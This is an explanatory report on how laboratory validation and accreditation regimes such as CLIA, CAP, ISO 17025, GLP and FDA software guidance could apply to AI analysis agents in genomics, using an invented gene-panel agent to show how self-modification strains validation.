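# Using Clinical and Laboratory Validation Rules to Certify AI Analysis Agents

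## Fixed pipelines, AI analysis agents and what validation means

Laboratories that test patients' samples, food, water or new drugs must validate a method, meaning show that it works, before anyone relies on its results. They must also validate any software that helps produce those results. Genetics nearly always involves such software, because a sequencing machine produces millions of short DNA sequences that a chain of programs turns into a finding about one patient. A person normally fixes the order of those programs in advance. An AI analysis agent, usually a large language model with access to tools, works from a goal instead. It plans the analysis, writes or runs code, reads the output and decides what to do next.

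Such agents are no longer rare. In *Evaluating Agentic Bioinformatics through Function, Evidence, and Validation*, Pham and Hy (2026) mapped 109 agents and closely related systems across genomics, drug discovery and other fields. They found that the ability to plan and run tools had advanced faster than the means of replaying an analysis, tracing its evidence or testing it independently. This gap is awkward for laboratories, which must be able to show inspectors all three.

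### Validation, verification, accreditation and certification

Much of the vocabulary comes from two international standards bodies, ISO and the IEC. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020) defines validation as confirming with objective evidence that something is plausible for a specific intended use, and verification as confirming that something is true. Its notes add that validation applies to claims about a future use, while verification applies to claims about results already obtained.

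Laboratories use the words more narrowly. INAB's *Minimum verification requirements for ISO 17025 and ISO 15189 testing laboratories* (2025), a policy of the Irish accreditation board, defines validation as confirming that a method meets the requirements of an intended use. Verification confirms that a laboratory can match, with its own staff and equipment, the performance found in an earlier validation. *Verification or validation, that is the question*, by Antonelli, Padoan and colleagues, defines validation as verification "where the specified requirements are adequate for the intended use". Validation therefore checks whether the performance targets were the right ones, as well as whether the method met them. The intended use is the stated purpose, samples, users and setting for which the laboratory claims performance.

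A laboratory that tests for inherited cancer risk might buy a kit that the FDA, the US regulator of drugs and medical devices, has cleared for blood samples. If the laboratory follows the instructions, it only has to verify the kit, by running samples with known answers and checking that the results match the manufacturer's performance figures. If it then starts to accept saliva, for which the manufacturer claimed nothing, it must validate the test, because nobody has shown that the test works on saliva. It must also validate any test it designs itself. APHL's *Verification and Validation 101*, a guide for American laboratories, makes the same distinction, with verification for an unmodified test that the FDA has cleared or approved and validation for a modified or home-made one. INAB's examples of when a laboratory must validate also include "changes involving new technology", which would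 seem to cover replacing a fixed program with an agent.

Accreditation applies to a laboratory, not to a test. ISO/IEC define it as a third party's formal statement that a body is competent, impartial and consistent in specific work. Certification is a third party's statement about anything else, such as a product, a process or a person. An accreditation body might therefore find the cancer laboratory competent to do hereditary testing, while another body certifies the company that makes its kits. ISO writes standards but does not issue certificates. An agent fits these categories badly because it is software, which laboratories validate, but it also chooses how to do the work. Laboratories have so far left that choice to staff, whose competence an accreditor examines.

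### One gene panel, two systems

DNA is a long text in four letters, and a gene is a stretch of it that usually carries the instructions for a protein. A variant is a place where a person's DNA differs from a reference copy. Most variants are harmless, but some inherited variants in genes such as *BRCA1* and *BRCA2* raise the risk of breast, ovarian and other cancers. A gene panel reads a chosen set of genes in one test. *Development and analytical validation of a 25-gene next generation sequencing panel* (Judkins, Leclair and colleagues, 2015) describes the validation, at the company Myriad, of a panel that assesses the risk of cancer in eight tissues.

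Suppose a hospital laboratory offers a similar panel. Its intended use is to find small inherited variants in 25 genes, using DNA from the blood of adults referred by a specialist. A sequencing machine reads the DNA in short fragments called reads, most under 250 letters long, and gives each letter a quality score. A score of 20 means a 1 in 100 chance that the letter is wrong, and a score of 30 means a 1 in 1,000 chance.

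System A is a fixed pipeline. *Standards and Guidelines for Validating Next-Generation Sequencing Bioinformatics Pipelines* (Roy, Coldren and colleagues, 2018), a joint recommendation of two American pathology associations, defines a pipeline as algorithms "executed in a predefined sequence". System A's sequence has four steps. Alignment finds where each read belongs in the reference text. Variant calling lists the differences between the aligned reads and the reference. Filtering flags or removes differences that look like machine artefacts. Annotation adds information from databases about each remaining variant, such as how common it is and how it alters the protein. A geneticist then interprets the list and signs the report.

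Filtering removes variants before the geneticist sees them. Suppose a patient has a harmful *BRCA2* variant at a position covered by only 15 reads. A filter that requires at least 20 reads would remove the variant, and the geneticist would never learn of it, while a filter that requires 10 would keep it. Roy and colleagues call thorough validation of such filters "absolutely critical" for this reason. System A at least applies the same threshold to every patient, and the laboratory knows what it is.

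System B is an agent. It receives the same files and the goal of finding the clinically significant inherited variants in these 25 genes and drafting a report. It inspects the quality of the reads, picks an aligner and a variant caller, chooses thresholds based on what it has seen, writes a script where no tool fits, and goes back a step if the output looks odd. Afterwards it keeps notes for later cases. One note might record that samples from a certain clinic arrive in poor condition and need a threshold of 10 reads instead of 20. With that note, the agent may correctly report a variant on Thursday that it would have missed in a patient from the same clinic on Monday. The lower threshold could easily be the better choice, and a good bioinformatician might have made it too, but nobody tested the panel with it.

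A fixed sequence does not guarantee good analysis either. According to Pham and Hy, a conventional workflow engine typically fails by correctly executing an inappropriate workflow. Agents typically fail by planning poorly, misusing evidence or validating too little.

### What such agents do in 2026

System B is invented, but each of its behaviors exists in some real system. The closest match is Bioinfoysis. *Bioinfoysis Technical Report* (DeepAutonomy Team, 2026) describes it as a group of cooperating agents. A planner turns a request into a checklist and hands one step at a time to a researcher, which searches literature and databases, or to a coder, which writes and runs scripts. After every step the planner reads the result and may add a step or rewrite a pending one, but it cannot alter finished steps. An unexpected table layout or a failed script is enough to trigger a change. When a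 run is complete, the system saves selected conclusions to a memory that later runs can use, but it saves nothing from failed runs.

ClinGeX starts from an existing list of variants and carries out the later analysis, including deciding whether a variant causes disease. Zheng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent*, built it around 105 "skills", small executable procedures for following a guideline, searching a source or running an analysis. For each request, the system selects the relevant skills and works out their order. Its repeat consistency, a measure of agreement between repeated runs, ranged from 87.9% to 93.7% on three kinds of task, whereas a fixed pipeline on unchanged files should reach 100%. Eleven professionals used ClinGeX in their own work for a month and gave feedback on 96 analyses, adopting its conclusions fully or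 partly in 94.8% of them. They chose those analyses themselves, so the figure is a poor guide to a laboratory's whole workload.

A more cautious design keeps the language model away from the sequence data. In *BaseCamp* (Bandara, Liang and colleagues, 2026), established programs do all the alignment, calling and annotation, while six agents choose and configure the programs, read their output and decide what to do next. This preserves the reproducibility of the existing tools less fully than Bandara and colleagues argue. A variant caller that gives identical output for identical settings will still produce different lists of variants if the agent picks different settings, and Bandara and colleagues themselves point out that a filtering decision affects every later result without notice.

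A laboratory that wants a System B no longer has to build one, because large AI companies sell comparable tools for research. Anthropic's *Claude Science AI workbench* has a coordinating agent with more than 60 skills and database connections, including some for genomics, and it attaches a history to every output showing how the agent made it. OpenAI offers a plugin for analysing sequencing data in its coding agent, Codex, which according to R&D World is open to all users.

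### The parts of an agent

Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents*, write an agent system as

Π = (Γ, {ψ}, {C}, {W}).

Γ is the architecture, the control program that selects the next step or sub-agent. ψ is the language model. C is the context, which includes the prompt and memory, and W is the set of tools. For laboratory purposes, it helps to list retrieval separately and to add the serving system, meaning the software and hardware that run the model.

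| Part | In System B | Can it differ between two runs of one case? | Can it change over months? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control program | Passes work from step to step | No, though the path through it can | Yes, with new releases |
| Model | Reads results and picks the next action | The weights (its learned numbers) stay the same; the output can differ, because the model usually draws its words at random from a probability distribution | Yes, if the supplier replaces or retrains it |
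| Prompt | Standing instructions, plus text that the agent assembles for each step | Yes, in the assembled part | Yes, if staff or the agent edit the instructions |
| Tools | Aligners, variant callers, the agent's own scripts | Yes, in the choice, the settings and any new script | Yes, through updates and additions |
| Retrieval | Searches of variant databases and literature | Yes, if the agent words a search differently | Yes, as the databases grow |
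| Memory | Notes from earlier cases | Yes, if the agent has added a note in between | Yes, by design |
| Serving system | Computes the model's output | Yes, through small numerical differences | Yes, with new hardware or software |

These parts make up the configuration, which is everything that can change an output other than the input. System A also has a configuration, and its databases grow too, but people change its programs and settings on dates they can record.

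The components around an agent's language model can affect accuracy more than the choice of model. When the DeepAutonomy Team switched off Bioinfoysis's memory module, accuracy on a set of 205 questions fell by 22 percentage points. Swapping one company's language model for another's lowered it by two points. A laboratory that records only which model it used therefore leaves out much of what can affect the agent's accuracy.

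### Four kinds of self-modification

An agent that changes its plan halfway through a case has not modified itself. The plan ends with the case. Self-modification is a change that the agent makes to itself and that affects later work, and Gao and colleagues likewise require a persistent effect before they count an agent as self-evolving. They describe the process as a function:

Πⱼ₊₁ = f(Πⱼ, τⱼ, rⱼ).

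Agent Πⱼ handles case j and records its actions as τⱼ. The rule f combines that record with feedback rⱼ to produce the agent for the next case. If a laboratory validates Π₀ and applies the rule after every patient, the 101st patient gets Π₁₀₀, which may differ from the validated agent by as many as 100 small changes.

The mildest change is to the agent's memory. The agent stores a fact or a lesson, like System B's note about the clinic with poor samples, and the programs stay the same. But the agent can change a threshold because of the note, which can remove a variant.

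Changes to prompts affect more cases than notes do, because a prompt applies to every case and a note applies only when the agent looks it up. *MatOS* (2026), which describes an agent system for materials research, cites PromptBreeder as a method that searches for better prompts automatically. In the gene-panel laboratory, an agent using such a method might rewrite its own standing instruction on when to ask a geneticist for help.

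An agent can also alter its tools or code. BioAgent, which carries out laboratory protocols, began with an empty skill library and, according to *BioAgent* (2026), acquired 20 skills for its first task. For the second, it reused 17 unchanged, revised two and added five. People were heavily involved, with 180 accepted demonstrations for the first task and 54 for the second. The two revised skills are the ones that would worry a laboratory, because each replaced a procedure that had already passed its checks with a different one under the same name. Some systems even rewrite the agent's own program, and *MatOS* lists the Darwin Gödel Machine among the studies of this.

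Finally, an agent may change its own weights, the numbers inside the model that training sets. A laboratory can judge a new note, prompt or script by reading it, but it has to infer the effect of a change to billions of numbers from tests. Many learning agents avoid this problem by leaving the weights alone. *Process-Reward Tactic Evolution for Long-Horizon Bioinformatics Workflows* (2026) describes one that stores what it learns as a library of executable "tactics", each with conditions for its use and a check on its result. BaseCamp's developers fine-tune its models on past quality reports and filtering decisions. This changes the configuration but is not self-modification, because the agent does not do it.

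There is a real case for letting agents learn. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) describes how a measurement protocol that a system refines on one cancer case becomes available for every later one, and predicts that reliability will grow with the number of patients. That may be right, but the system would also carry a mistaken lesson over to every later patient, and a validation done before it began learning does not test whether its lessons are correct.

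### What lets a past test license future use

A validation study ends on a particular day with a finite number of samples. The patients come afterwards, and the laboratory treats its success on the samples as a reason to trust the result for each of them. That inference needs premises. Which premises let a past test license future use, and does an agent satisfy them? Laboratory practice leans on five:

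1. The steps are fixed, so that the next patient's sample goes through the procedure that the laboratory tested.
2. Results repeat, within limits that the laboratory knows, when it analyses the same sample again.
3. The test cases represent routine cases in sample type, kind of variant and difficulty.
4. The version stays put, and nothing that can alter an output changes without a fresh check.
5. A qualified person answers for the result and has the authority to reject it.

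The guideline by Roy and colleagues includes most of these as plain instructions. Laboratories should lock the configuration and software versions during validation, test on the same hardware and software they will use for patients' samples, and confirm a representative set of variants against independent data. Changing the pipeline, "even if just one line of computer code," without an appropriate level of revalidation is unacceptable. The professional who approves the validation remains responsible for overseeing the whole analysis, including any component that an outside company runs.

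For System A, the second premise depended mostly on chemistry, machines and people, because the software repeated exactly. In System B, the software varies too. The premises can also fail separately. A laboratory could satisfy the fourth premise by freezing the agent's model, prompts, tools and memory, but the agent might still require 20 reads on one run and 10 on the next.

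## What CLIA, CAP, ISO 17025, GLP and the FDA each require

The rules for System B would depend on who runs it and why. In the hospital laboratory, it would come under CLIA, the US rules for clinical laboratories, and perhaps also under the accreditation program of the College of American Pathologists (CAP). A food laboratory could use the same agent to measure lead in rice under the ISO/IEC 17025 standard. A drug company could use it to analyse rat tissue under Good Laboratory Practice (GLP). If a company sold it to hospitals for diagnosing patients, the FDA could treat it as a medical device.

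Only the FDA would be judging the agent itself. CLIA certifies laboratories and CAP accredits them, and both look at each of a laboratory's tests. ISO/IEC 17025 covers a laboratory's competence, and GLP covers how a laboratory conducted a particular study. A buyer would therefore learn very little about whether an agent works from a vendor's truthful claim that accredited laboratories use it.

### CLIA and the performance of a test

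The Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA) require a federal certificate for any facility that examines material from the human body to diagnose, prevent or treat disease, according to *CMS Seeks Broad Stakeholder Input on CLIA Regulations* (2026), a summary by the law firm Epstein Becker Green. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) runs the certification program. A laboratory can qualify by passing a government inspection or by getting accredited by a private body that CMS has approved.

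The laboratory holds the certificate, but the rules also cover each "test system". *Laboratory Requirements*, in the online federal regulations (eCFR), defines a test system as the instructions, instruments, equipment, reagents and supplies that a laboratory needs to produce a result. The definition does not mention software, though a gene panel cannot produce a result without it.

Section 493.1253, in the eCFR's *Analytic Systems*, sets the central requirement for a new test. It makes the distinction between verification and validation legally binding, though its term for validation is establishing performance. For an unmodified test that the FDA has cleared or approved, the laboratory must verify accuracy, precision and reportable range before reporting any patient's result, and must check that the manufacturer's normal values suit its own patients. For a modified or in-house test, the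 laboratory must establish all of these figures itself, along with analytical sensitivity and specificity.

| Characteristic | Meaning | In the 25-gene panel | Must the laboratory check it for an unmodified, FDA-cleared test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Closeness of the result to the right answer | How often the panel reports the correct letters in samples with known variants | Yes |
| Precision | Agreement between repeated results on the same sample | Whether the same blood gives the same variants on another day or with another operator | Yes |
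| Reportable range | The span of results over which the laboratory has shown the test to be accurate | The stretches of the 25 genes, and the kinds of variant, that the laboratory can report reliably | Yes |
| Reference interval | The values to expect in a stated population, such as 95% of healthy people | The harmless variation to expect in people without the disease | Yes, for its own patients |
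| Analytical sensitivity | The smallest amount the test can detect; in sequencing, usually the share of real variants it finds | How many of 100 real variants the panel reports | No |
| Analytical specificity | Whether the test responds only to its target, despite interfering substances | Whether the panel reports a false variant because a gene such as *PMS2* has a near-copy elsewhere in the DNA | No |

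For a home-made test, the last item on the list is any other characteristic that the test's performance requires. This item best fits the properties that separate System B from System A, such as how often repeated runs give the same variants, or how often the agent picks an unsuitable tool. But the regulation does not name these properties, so a laboratory and its inspector could disagree about whether anyone has to measure them. Section 493.1253 also sets no pass mark for any characteristic, so in practice the laboratory's director decides how accurate the test must be.

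Suppose the hospital buys System B as an FDA-cleared product and verifies it. If the staff later rewrite its instructions, they have modified the test and must establish its performance from scratch. The agent could rewrite its own instructions with the same effect on patients, but the regulation refers only to a laboratory that modifies a test. The safer reading is that the laboratory is responsible for the agent's changes because it chose to run software that modifies itself.

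The rules on later checks are more clearly outdated. Laboratories calibrate an instrument by adjusting it against samples of known concentration, and calibration verification confirms that the adjustment still holds. A laboratory must repeat this verification at least every six months, and also after a complete change of reagents, major maintenance or the replacement of a critical part. The rules don't list software changes as a trigger. Replacing the language model inside System B could change far more results than a new batch of reagents, but the laboratory would have to reason by analogy, treating the model as a critical part or the altered panel as a new test.

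The regulation also requires a manual that explains step by step how to perform every test, and the director must sign each change to a procedure before anyone uses it. A laboratory can easily write such a manual for System A, but it is unclear what the steps would be for System B.

### What CAP adds

The College of American Pathologists (CAP) is a professional association and one of the private accreditors that CMS has approved. It accredits more than 8,300 laboratories, according to its letter to the federal health department (College of American Pathologists, 2026). Its inspectors use checklists that turn general duties into specific items a laboratory either can or cannot show. The checklists require the director to ensure that the laboratory validates or verifies every new test, instrument and method before using it on patients. CAP states that this includes AI and machine-learning algorithms.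 The checklists also require controls, measures and corrective actions for performance that drifts over time.

For sequencing, the molecular pathology checklist adds items specific to the software pipeline, including validation, control of upgrades and the ability to trace which version produced a given patient's report. CLIA's regulations contain no requirements this specific.

CAP's advice is also stricter than CLIA about AI tools that the FDA has already reviewed. Albert (2025), writing in CAP's magazine, *CAP TODAY*, told laboratories that they need to fully validate even a purchased tool with FDA authorisation. CLIA would require only verification if the laboratory used the tool unmodified. The wording in the letter to the health department is "validated or verified", so the magazine's advice may go beyond the formal requirement.

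Albert describes one such validation, at the University of Texas Medical Branch in Galveston. The pathology department wanted to use a commercial algorithm that marks suspected prostate cancer on images of tissue. It chose 318 slides from its archive, 104 with cancer and 214 without, and deliberately included small cancers, unusual forms and benign tissue that looks like cancer. A pathologist reviewed every slide to confirm the diagnosis. The algorithm rated 91% of the cancerous slides as high probability and the rest as medium, so it missed none. It also rated two of the 214 benign slides as high probability, a specificity of 99%. The department then began using the algorithm as a second check, with pathologists still reading every slide.

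This is a good model for a tool that gives one rating per slide. It would need a lot of changes for System B, which makes dozens of choices before it reaches a result. An archive of 318 cases could show how often the final report was right given the choices the agent made during the study, but it would provide much less evidence about choices the agent had not yet made.

CAP also argues in its letter that CLIA already requires laboratories to assess the performance of medical devices every six months, and it applies this requirement to AI. The duty exists, but it is for calibration verification, which the regulation defines as testing materials "of known concentration". That definition fits a machine that measures glucose. Extending it to a program that lists DNA variants is sensible, but goes beyond the regulation's wording.

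### ISO/IEC 17025 and ISO 15189

ISO/IEC 17025:2017 covers testing and calibration laboratories of every kind, from food chemistry to forensic science. A national accreditation body examines the laboratory and lists the activities it has found the laboratory competent to perform. The standard is voluntary, but regulators and customers often require it.

Like CLIA, clause 7.2 of ISO 17025 requires laboratories to verify standard methods and validate methods they develop or modify themselves. The laboratory decides how extensive the validation should be, based on the application. The standard suggests several techniques: measuring reference materials, comparing results with those of another validated method, taking part in comparisons between laboratories, and deliberately varying conditions such as temperature to see whether the results change. If the laboratory later changes a validated method,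 it must determine the effect of the change and revalidate the method if the change undermines the original validation.

An agent that always followed one method could do well under this clause. The standard permits a departure from a method only if it has been documented, technically justified, authorised and accepted by the customer. A human chemist who departs from the method on a difficult sample fills in a form. System B might depart from it on every sample, so the laboratory would have to treat those choices as part of the method and validate them with it.

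Clause 7.6 requires the laboratory to evaluate measurement uncertainty, the spread of values within which the true one could reasonably lie. It has to identify every significant source. If the sources are independent, the laboratory combines their standard uncertainties as

u = √(u₁² + u₂² + u₃² + …).

Suppose a laboratory measures lead in rice, and the chemistry contributes an uncertainty of 4% and the calibration 2%. The combined uncertainty is √(16 + 4), or about 4.5%. If the laboratory lets an agent decide how to subtract the background signal, and the agent's choices differ enough between runs to add 3%, the total rises to √(16 + 4 + 9), or about 5.4%. Laboratories usually report double this figure, so a result of 0.20 milligrams per kilogram would carry a margin of about 0.022 instead of 0.018. That might be acceptable, because the standard allows a method to vary as long as the laboratory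 knows by how much and the result is still precise enough for its purpose. A wrong choice of method that shifts the answer by half, once in 200 samples, is harder to deal with, because a single margin describes rare, large errors badly.

Clause 7.11 of ISO 17025, on data and information management, covers software. The laboratory must validate the systems that collect, process, record or report its data before introducing them. It must also authorise, document and validate every change, including configuration changes. Under a note to the clause, the laboratory may consider commercial off-the-shelf software in general use sufficiently validated within the range of applications it was designed for.

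A supplier would have a weak argument for bringing an agent under that note, even though millions of people use the large language models inside such agents. A spreadsheet program is designed to add columns of numbers, and millions of users would notice if it added wrongly. A general-purpose language model has no comparably definite range of application, and its popularity for writing emails is not evidence of how well it sets a threshold for reads of *BRCA2*. The note could reasonably cover the database in which the agent stores its files.

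ISO 15189:2022 applies the same general approach to medical laboratories, with a focus on patients. It covers everything from the doctor's request and sample collection to interpreting the result and advising the doctor. It requires a director with defined responsibilities and calls for laboratories to consider the risk to patients throughout. Suppliers are expected to validate software, and laboratories to verify that it functions. This division works only if the supplier has validated the software for a use similar to the laboratory's.

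ISO 15189 also has rules for laboratories that let a computer select, review and release results. The laboratory must specify and approve the criteria in advance, validate them, check them again after changes that could affect them, and be able to suspend automatic release quickly. These rules suit an agent fairly well, if the agent cannot change the criteria. A laboratory could let System B draft reports freely but release only those that pass checks the agent cannot edit.

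Neither ISO standard replaces CLIA in the United States. EU law, however, requires a hospital that makes its own diagnostic tests to comply with ISO 15189 or with equivalent national rules.

### Good Laboratory Practice and the conduct of a study

A company usually has to test a new drug on animals before testing it on people. GLP is the set of rules for these safety studies. The US rules are in 21 CFR Part 58, which the FDA issued in 1978 after finding serious faults, and some fraud, in studies companies had submitted.

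Part 58 requires a written protocol for each study, standard operating procedures, a study director with overall responsibility, and a quality assurance unit whose members do not work on the studies they inspect. The facility must archive the raw data so that an outsider can reconstruct what happened. The FDA inspects facilities and can refuse to rely on a study or disqualify a facility, but it does not issue GLP certificates.

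GLP protects the link between the report and what the laboratory actually did. It has few requirements for the quality of the method itself, so a study could follow its protocol perfectly and still use a poor way of counting liver lesions. This makes GLP easier for agents to satisfy than CLIA in one respect, since an agent can record every command it runs in more detail than any technician would. But GLP can also be harder to satisfy. If System B writes a new script halfway through a rat study, it may have departed from the approved procedures, and Part 58 requires the study director to authorise every such departure.

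The American GLP rule barely mentions computers. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that accept one another's GLP studies, published fuller guidance in 2016 as its document No. 17 on computerised systems. The guidance covers a system from purchase or development through daily use to retirement. The facility's management must make sure each system is fit for its purpose, with more thorough validation where a documented risk assessment shows a greater threat to the data. Changes go through a formal procedure, and the facility reviews the system periodically to confirm it remains valid.

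Document No. 17 is stricter about purchased software than ISO/IEC 17025. The facility has to show that an off-the-shelf product suits its own use, and a spreadsheet template with added formulas or macros counts as software the facility developed. By the same logic, every script that System B writes during a study would be in-house software, even if the agent came from a well-known company.

### The FDA and the manufacturer

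The FDA's requirements focus on the product. A company that wants to sell a diagnostic device generally has to show that the device is safe and effective for a stated intended use, or that it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The agency's software rules therefore apply to manufacturers, not to hospital laboratories that only use a device.

*General Principles of Software Validation*, guidance that the FDA issued in 2002, is the oldest of the current documents. It calls for the usual evidence that software suits its intended use, and also for evidence that the software consistently meets its requirements. The FDA would not accept testing alone because even a short program can have too many branches for anyone to test them all. A developer also needs clear requirements, design reviews and control over changes.

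According to the guidance, the FDA traced 242 of 3,140 medical device recalls between 1992 and 1998 to software. Of those 242, 192 (79%) involved faults introduced when the software was changed after its first release. Human developers made these changes to conventional programs, presumably to improve them, so the figure doesn't measure how often an agent's changes to itself would do harm. It is still a strong reason not to assume that small improvements are safe.

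*Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality System Software*, which the FDA finalised in September 2025, replaced the part of the 2002 guidance on software that a manufacturer uses to make devices or run its quality system. The new guidance does not cover software that is itself a device. The manufacturer identifies the intended use of each function, considers what would happen if it failed, and concentrates its effort where a failure could foreseeably compromise safety. If the maker of a gene-panel kit used an agent to decide whether a batch was good enough to ship, that use would be high risk and require rigorous testing, usually from a script with expected results. If the agent only sorted training records, a few hours of exploratory testing might be enough.

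This approach suits agents better than the older habit of documenting everything equally, because exploratory testing can uncover odd behavior that test scripts don't cover. It also depends heavily on how narrowly the manufacturer can state the intended use, since an agent that may do anything with the company's files has virtually no low-risk functions.

The binding rule behind this guidance changed on February 2, 2026, when the FDA's Quality Management System Regulation took effect. It replaced most of the agency's own requirements with ISO 13485:2016, an international standard for medical device makers. Manufacturers must still validate the software they use in production and in their quality systems before its first use and, as appropriate, after changes, with effort proportionate to the risk. An agent therefore falls under the manufacturer's quality system when it is used in a kit factory,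 and under the laboratory's when it is used in the hospital that runs the kit.

### Who oversees an agent inside a laboratory's own test

For many genetic tests, the laboratory that designs the test also runs it and sells only the results. The FDA long maintained that it had authority over these laboratory-developed tests but mostly chose not to use it. In May 2024 it published a rule to phase in full regulation over four years.

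Laboratories and their associations sued. On March 31, 2025, a federal court in Texas struck down the rule, holding that laboratory-developed test services are not medical devices under the law. The court reasoned that a device is a physical product that a company makes and sells, while a laboratory-developed test is a professional service, for which Congress had created CLIA. The FDA restored the earlier wording of its regulations that September. The Association for Molecular Pathology (2026), one of the plaintiffs, interprets the decision to mean that CLIA is the only federal regime for these tests. CAP had wanted the court to scrap the rule but did not object to FDA involvement as such, according to Medtech Insight's *College of American Pathologists Supports FDA’s Role In LDTs, Not Its Rule*.

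For an agent, a lot now depends on who supplies it:

- If the hospital builds System B for its own panel and runs it in its own laboratory, the agent is part of a laboratory-developed test. CLIA applies, and no federal agency reviews the agent before patients' results depend on it. States may add requirements, as New York does with its own review of in-house tests.
- If a company sells System B to hospitals for finding disease-causing variants, the agent is a product with a medical purpose. The ruling did not remove the FDA's authority over such products. Congress has exempted some software that supports doctors' decisions, but the exemption excludes software that analyses signals from a diagnostic instrument.
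- If the hospital adapts a general agent that its maker sells only for research, the maker has claimed no medical use. The burden of validation then falls almost entirely on the hospital, which is also the party that knows least about how the model works.

In a fourth arrangement, which is the most uncertain, the hospital sequences the DNA and sends the files to a company that runs the agent and returns a list of variants. CLIA defines a laboratory by its examination of materials from the human body, and the company handles only data. Epstein Becker Green describes a general consensus, based on CMS's guidance, that such "dry labs" fall outside CLIA.

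CMS took a similar position in a July 2026 proposal on payment for medical software. Reed Smith's *CMS proposes an interim payment policy for software as a medical service* explains that the agency proposed moving ten billing codes off the laboratory fee schedule because, in its view, secondary analyses of laboratory data do not need a CLIA-regulated entity. CAP objected and asked CMS to keep classifying these services as clinical laboratory services, according to TELCOR's *CAP Urges CMS to Reconsider Payment for Software-Based Diagnostic Services*. In July 2026, however, CMS also asked the public what data-only facilities do to generate results, which suggests that it has not settled the matter.

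"Secondary analysis" can mean calculating a risk score from a cholesterol result that a laboratory has already checked, or producing the result itself by turning raw reads into variants. An agent that identifies variants can miss one in *BRCA2* just as a faulty sequencing machine can, so there is little reason to regulate the machine and exempt the agent because it is in another building. The hospital would still be responsible for controls over its complete analytic process, even though that process would include software that it doesn't run and often can't inspect.

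### The 2026 debate over AI in CLIA

CMS's question about data-only facilities was part of a wider request for information, which it published with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention on July 16, 2026. The agencies also asked how laboratories use AI to interpret results and how they verify its performance, with comments due by September 14. The request does not change the rules, and Epstein Becker Green expects any new regulations to take one to three years.

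The agencies are doing this without their former expert panel, the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Advisory Committee (CLIAC), which the health department dissolved in 2025. The committee had already begun to look at the subject. *The role of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine learning (ML)* (2024) is the College of American Pathologists' statement to its April 2024 meeting. Associations can still write to CMS, and they have. But commenters do not have to respond to one another, and no standing committee now exists to work through laboratory experts' disagreements in public.

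The Association for Diagnostics & Laboratory Medicine (ADLM), which represents laboratory professionals, and the College of American Pathologists (CAP) disagree about whether CLIA should mention AI. In a February position statement, ADLM (2026) called for a modernised CLIA that explicitly addresses AI and machine learning, with standards for validating and verifying the tools. In *CLIA's future is on the table. See our recommendations* (2026), CAP urged regulators to keep the rules technology-neutral so that laboratories can adopt new tools under the existing specialties.

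CAP has a point, because a rule written for the AI of 2026 might be obsolete by the time it took effect. But the current text is not neutral, because it requires laboratories to recheck a test after a change of reagents or parts, which is what changed in a laboratory in 1992. A neutral rule would require a recheck after any change that could affect results, whether to a reagent, a part or a language model. CMS could write that rule without mentioning AI, and it would address much of ADLM's concern.

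The two associations agree more on substance than on drafting. In its September comments on the request, ADLM (2026) recommended holding AI tools to the same standards of expertise, quality systems, validation and monitoring as traditional testing. CAP likewise wants validation before use and monitoring afterwards. Both want developers to share information, and CAP goes further, saying that laboratories cannot adequately validate or monitor an AI system if its maker withholds essential information as proprietary. If regulators took that literally, it could rule out most commercial agents, because the leading AI companies publish neither the weights nor the full training data of their best models. Much would depend on what counts as "essential". A laboratory can measure an agent's error rate without seeing its weights, but that measurement is not meaningful if the supplier will not disclose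 when the model changes.

CAP also insists that pathologists interpret tests and that AI can only assist them. In its February letter, it adds that doctors should not be solely liable for harm from AI, especially from adaptive tools, which keep updating after deployment and can drift from the purpose for which a laboratory validated them. These positions are slightly in tension, because if the pathologist makes the decision, it is natural to hold the pathologist responsible for it. CAP answers that developers know things about a tool's design that no user could discover. That seems right for a hidden change to a model, but less convincing when a pathologist signs off on an implausible variant without looking at it.

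ADLM's policy report, *Artificial intelligence in laboratory medicine*, goes further and proposes laboratory quality systems as the foundation for governing AI throughout health care, including outside programs that would test AI tools the way proficiency testing tests laboratories. Laboratories have decades of experience defining intended uses, checking performance and investigating failures, but it is less certain that this experience extends to agents. Matthew Hanna, who chairs CAP's AI committee, told Albert that the field was "still wrapping our heads around how we validate these systems", and he was talking mainly about tools far simpler than System B. Both organizations also have a stake in the proposal, since CAP sells accreditation and proficiency testing and ADLM's members would staff the governance it recommends.

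CLIA's performance characteristics concern analytical validity, meaning whether the test finds what is in the sample. The Association for Molecular Pathology wants the regulations to require clinical validity too, meaning evidence that the finding is connected to the patient's disease. It would accept many kinds of evidence, from published literature and guidelines to clinical trials. The two kinds of validity are easy to separate for System A, because the pipeline lists the variants and a geneticist decides what they mean. System B drafts the whole report, so a laboratory could establish excellent analytical sensitivity for it and still not know how often it calls a harmless variant dangerous.

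These rules leave the laboratory director a great deal of discretion, so the director's qualifications matter. CMS has proposed dropping the requirement that doctoral scientists who direct high-complexity laboratories hold board certification, and ADLM (2026) strongly opposed the proposal in October. It would be odd to loosen the requirement now, when the director decides whether an AI agent is good enough to use on patients.

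### Instrument, method, software or analyst

Every regime sorts the contents of a laboratory into categories and requires a different form of proof for each. None of these categories was written for AI agents, so the one a laboratory picks for an agent determines the proof required.

Treating the agent as an instrument has some practical appeal, because laboratories verify instruments before use, check their function and take them out of service when they fail. COLA's *Verifying Performance Specifications* (2021), a primer from another CLIA accreditor, tells laboratories with several instruments for the same test to verify each one. The same rule would be useful for agents. Two hospitals might install identical copies of System B, but after a year of separate notes they would have two different systems, and data from one would no longer be evidence of how the other performs. The comparison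 fails where the agent decides what to measure or how to process the signal, because an instrument does neither.

Those decisions belong to a method, but System B is not really a method either, since it may use different methods on different days. A laboratory could validate every method System B can use and still not know whether the agent picks the right one.

The law classes an AI agent as software. ISO/IEC 17025 lists software among a laboratory's equipment, and the FDA and the OECD both have detailed guidance on it. Treating an agent as software means keeping version records, controlling access and testing after changes, all of which it needs. However, software validation starts from a specification of what the program should do. System A has one, but System B's is little more than "find the clinically significant variants", which is what a laboratory would tell a new employee.

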